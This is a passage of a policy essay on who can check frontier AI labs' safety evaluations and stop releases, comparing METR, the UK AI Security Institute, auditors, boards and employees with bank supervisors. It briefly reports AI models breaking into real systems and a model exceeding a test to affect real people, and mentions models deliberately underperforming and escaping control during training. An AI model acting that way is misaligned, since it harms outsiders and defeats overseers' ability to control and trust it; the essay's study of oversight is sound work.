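The process also relies on employees feeling free to object. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they acted outside their jobs, and write that the dismissals and unclear rules have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but their warning applies directly to the dissent report, because an employee who fears losing their job could understate their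 objections and the file would still look complete.

### What labs publish so far

Labs already publish some of this evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that their frameworks set general conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations. However, the frameworks seldom give the score at which the company would hold back a particular model. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI's first framework also promised "safety drills" to test how the company would cope with an emergency. There is no public account of such a drill.

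| Evidence | What labs have published | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Results and consequences set in advance | General thresholds and responses; numerical limits at xAI | A test plan for a particular model, fixed before testing |
| Time stamps | Dates of some findings and releases, as for Astra | Dates of the first commitments to a launch |
| Decision record | Some explanations of why a release went ahead | The result that would have stopped it |
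| Register of overrides | No known example | The whole register |
| Changed releases | Separate announcements, as for Claude Mythos Preview and Astra | A full list that includes dropped models |
| Dates and budgets that depend on results | OpenAI's statement that its largest run was waiting for smaller tests | The results that would have kept it waiting |
| Technical sign-off | OpenAI's automatic stops during training | A lock on release, and how often it held |
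| Rehearsals | OpenAI's promise of drills | Any account of what happened in one |

No major lab appears to publish a register of overrides, a decision record with a stopping result, or the outcome of a rehearsal. Labs may keep some of these internally. OpenAI should be able to produce a register fairly easily, because someone presumably records each case in which its leadership rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

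Outsiders could compare labs only if the labs also published this evidence in a common form. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose standard safety documentation, modelled partly on that used in nuclear energy and aviation software, so that others can verify a lab's claims and courts can assign liability. If labs shared a definition of an override, a lab could not report zero overrides merely because it defined the term more narrowly than its competitors.

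### What the evidence would cost

A binding stop condition delays some launches, including some harmless ones. If one release in five slips by two months, the average delay is about 12 days per release. That is modest over a year, but a two-month delay may coincide with a competitor's launch. Customers also wait, and eWeek expected OpenAI's pauses in training to lengthen release cycles for businesses that build on its models. Documentation takes time too. Buhl and colleagues think that templates and shared standards could reduce this work, and that a company which already manages its risks well would face little extra expense beyond the documentation.

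Rigid conditions can also be wrong. During Harrier's evaluation, the testers might discover that three of the simulated networks had a flaw that made them trivial to enter. A lab that had to obey the original limit would delay the model for no good reason, and next time it would be tempted to set a limit that no model could reach. The register of overrides lets the lab correct the mistake, as long as it records who did so and why. Fixed conditions also cover only dangers that someone anticipated. A list of stopping scores would not have caught the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for instance. A decision record therefore needs room for an expert's objection that has no score attached.

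Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A detailed test plan could show attackers what a model can do, or competitors how far a lab has got. If the test questions became public, they might also end up in future models' training data. Lawyers would worry most about the decision record. If Harrier's developer wrote that five break-ins would stop the release, went ahead after nine and was then sued over an attack, the other side would ask for that record first. Kierans and colleagues would count that as an advantage, but it gives a lab a reason to write vaguely or to decide in conversation instead of in writing.

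A lab can reduce these drawbacks by publishing a hash of each plan before testing and the plan itself a year later, with dangerous details removed. This takes almost no effort and stops the lab from rewriting the plan unnoticed in the meantime. But the test logs, internal schedules and contracts that would show whether the lab followed the plan will mostly stay secret, so someone with access to them would have to do the checking.

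## Who outside the lab can check, and who can stop a release?

Nobody who checks AI labs from outside has both a bank supervisor's access to records and its power to act on them. METR has had the closest look at a lab's own evidence, but it can only publish its conclusions. Governments and courts can stop a release, but they usually see much less of the evidence and have mostly acted after something went wrong.

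### What a supervisor can do to a bank

A bank needs its supervisor's permission to calculate capital with its own model. The supervisor can demand documents and data, question staff and send inspectors. It can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. A bank that loses permission must use the regulator's standard risk weights for the loans the model covered.

For insurers, EU law ties this power directly to the use test. An insurer that stops meeting the test must promptly give its supervisor a plan to fix this, or show that the failure has no material effect. If the insurer doesn't carry out the plan, the supervisor can make it return to the standard formula.

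The standard calculation usually costs the firm more. The riskiest borrowers in the German data were an exception, so a bank that lent mainly to such companies might not mind losing its model.

This fallback lets a supervisor reject a bank's figure without first working out the right one, because the rulebook already supplies a replacement. The bank stays open, can keep lending, and has a reason to return with better evidence. Without a fallback, a supervisor who distrusted a model would have to accept it or stop the bank from lending, and few officials would stop lending over a disputed estimate. The supervisor still has to notice the problem, however. German supervisors had the power to reject models but approved some that understated defaults.

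An AI lab's equivalent would be a standard set of safeguards that applies whenever an outside reviewer rejects the lab's own assessment. If a reviewer decided that the developer of the fictional model Harrier ran its hacking test carelessly, the developer would have to give outside access only to vetted security firms and monitor all internal use until it produced a better test. The reviewer would not have to prove that Harrier is dangerous. Neither California's law nor the EU's code contains such a rule. Labs sometimes treat a threshold as crossed because they cannot rule out that it has been, but then the lab itself decides whether its evidence is too weak.

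A fallback for labs would be harder to design than one for banks. It has to be burdensome enough that the lab would rather evaluate the model properly, and safe even if the reviewer's worst fears are correct. For a model that might escape its developer's control during training, the only safe fallback might be to stop the run. Reviewers would then hesitate to impose it, much as officials hesitate to close a bank.

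### Checking the assessment and checking the decision

A reviewer can check whether Harrier's evaluation is right, or whether its developer acted on it. Hacking experts would check the evaluation by repeating the tests with better tools to see whether Harrier could break into more than nine networks. An auditor with little knowledge of hacking could check whether the developer acted on it by comparing dates, approvals and overrides.

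Outside reviewers can check whether a lab's safety assessment is right and whether the lab acts on it, and a lab can pass one check and fail the other. Credit Suisse's limits correctly showed that Archegos was dangerous, but the bank did not enforce them. The Ministry of Defence relied on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, which was wrong. Most outside reviewers of AI labs have so far concentrated on whether the assessment is right.

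### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. After an early review, it acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and kept the original available. The criticism therefore seems to have improved the report, but Anthropic had released the model, Claude Opus 4.6, months earlier.

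The next report, published on 14 August according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Two months later, METR reviewed that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

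Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If they are right, Anthropic cannot apply its conclusion to a more capable model and would have to assess the risk again, with methods that its reviewers do not trust to find a problem.

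They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither. But readers could not have known about a vetoed review, so the absence of a veto in the published ones is weak evidence that the company tolerates criticism.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require them to remove some sensitive details.

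METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, published on 5 November, shows what this kind of access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

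METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Its main statistical estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

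Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and these estimates fall on both sides of it. Eleven weeks of outside review inside the company did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. An outside reviewer can remove the suspicion that a lab is hiding a clear answer, but if the evidence is ambiguous, someone still has to decide what the lab must do in the meantime.

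METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told a smaller group. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone who could read both versions could have noticed the difference, but it is milder than a bank reporting one default rate and pricing loans using another, because the private report did not contradict the public one.

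Readers of METR's study face a similar difficulty because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the argument has gaps but have to trust METR about the missing evidence.

The prospect of an outside check can also make a lab examine its own records more closely. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

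### Is METR independent enough?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier company admit evaluators like METR's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators station inside banks.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

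METR is more independent financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore does not need fees from the labs, but it does need them to keep giving it access. The October review suggests that this dependence has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic.

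The objection about authority is stronger. A supervisor stationed in a bank works for an institution that can withdraw the bank's permission to use its own model, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. The scale differs too. The European Central Bank sent teams to inspect models at dozens of banks, while METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on one question at one lab.

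Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. In November, Amodei included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law requiring labs to admit evaluators would answer part of this objection, because a lab could not remove them after a bad review.

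### OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI has also let in outside evaluators for shorter periods. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one person for three weeks to test how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they arrived. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs, although the Hugging Face attack had also given it reason to do so.

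METR also tests some models before release, and published summaries of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These tests can be done in time to affect a launch, unlike METR's reviews of risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Asking several labs the same questions in the same period makes it harder for one of them to look safe by choosing an easier test.

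The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, depends less on the labs for money and staff, but it needs their cooperation to test models with the usual safeguards turned off. It can publish its findings, but it cannot block a release because it is not a regulator.

In August 2026 the institute published a report on a test in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute could find and disclose the problem without Anthropic. But it had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time, so the test exposed outsiders to harm. Evaluators who handle dangerous models also need someone to check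 their precautions.

### Checking whether a lab followed its rules

About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it kept to the main procedural commitments in its policy. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its risk reports on time and sent them to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so Anthropic could easily pass even if its executives had decided on a release before reading the risk report. The policy also does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

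In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues proposed a broader check, in which an independent reviewer would assess whether a company complies with its whole framework. The paper offers minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review. It also considers how the findings could guide the company's later decisions, which matters most for whether evaluations govern those decisions. If Harrier's developer had to fix a serious breach before its next release, the review could change what the developer does.

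*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) goes further. It proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards, so they would check both the assessment and the company's compliance. Its four levels of assurance range from examining particular systems for a limited time to verifying the company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's work at Anthropic has moved some way up this scale, but it still relies heavily on what the company chooses to show.

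Few people could do this work. An auditor has to know how a model might deliberately underperform on a test, and most people with that knowledge work at labs or have friends who do. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models. Checking whether a lab followed its own procedure requires more common skills, so ordinary auditors could do much of that work and leave the technical questions to specialists.

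A second difficulty is keeping the lab's information secret, since an auditor's files would be valuable to hackers and competitors. Homewood and colleagues count this security risk among the main drawbacks of compliance reviews. In 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors can work on the lab's premises and equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, but the lab then controls the computers they use to investigate it.

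Auditors who depend on their clients may also go easy on them, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and says that a reviewer's success should not depend entirely on working for AI companies. The trust must approve the reviewer. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. A firm that large can survive the loss of one client, but it may hope to sell other services to the labs it checks. Regulators could weaken the incentive to be lenient by choosing the auditor themselves and charging the lab for the work.

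### Boards, the trust and employees

A lab's board has formal power over its executives. OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decision to accept a risk. In November 2023 it used a much greater power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. This showed that a board may be unable to enforce an unpopular decision, though the dispute did not concern a test result. Directors would have a better chance of stopping a release if the company's own framework clearly required it.

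At Anthropic, the trust elects a majority of the directors. The executives make a decision before the trust and the board learn of it, unless a risk report relies heavily on marginal risk and needs their approval. The trust could replace directors who ignored a danger, but too slowly to stop an imminent launch. There is no public account of the board or the trust blocking a release.

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. GovAI considers these conditions narrow and writes that Anthropic will otherwise be "grading its own homework". Anthropic met its research threshold as a company in November but found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Whether the next report needs a review may depend on which of these findings Anthropic applies. If a review is required, the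 executives will already have approved the report before the reviewer sees it. The reviewer receives it within a week of the board and trust and has 30 days to comment.

Banks also have internal auditors, who must review the rating system at least once a year and are independent of the staff who run it. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its policy, but does not say how often or who will do it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the August risk report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. An auditor who regularly checked that each promised safeguard was running might have found the gap sooner.

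Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice an override in time to stop it. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, staff must be able to send it to a director. The policy contains no similar rule for the chief executive, who makes the final decisions with that officer. An employee can also go to California's Attorney General, but may hesitate after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

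### Access without power, and power without access

| Who checks | What they can see | What they mainly check | When | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | Private versions of the reports | Whether the assessment is right | Two to three months after publication | None |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Both the assessment and whether the lab keeps its commitments | During development and use | None |
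| UK AI Security Institute | Models with safeguards off | Whether a model is dangerous | When the lab gives it access | None |
| Anthropic's procedural reviewer | Records of its procedures | Whether the lab followed its policy | About once a year | None |
| Anthropic's trust | Risk reports, staff feedback and briefings | Both | Usually after the executives decide | Can reject a report that relies on marginal risk |
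| OpenAI's board | The leadership's decisions | Both | Before or after release | Can reverse a decision |
| Governments and courts | What they request or obtain by legal order | Mainly whether the lab broke the law | So far, mostly after an incident | Can restrict a model or order changes |

The European Commission can have a model recalled, a California court could order OpenAI to change how it trains, and the US administration set a condition for the return of Anthropic's Fable in June. None of them needs a lab's consent. But they could act early more easily if evaluators inside the lab could bring them a doubtful assessment and the law then imposed standard safeguards until the lab had answered the doubts. The SAFE AI Act would do part of this by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

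Government evaluators could also face pressure. A government that wants its country's labs to stay ahead of foreign competitors could be reluctant to let an evaluator delay a release, just as a bank supervisor may be tempted to tolerate low estimates of risk to encourage lending.
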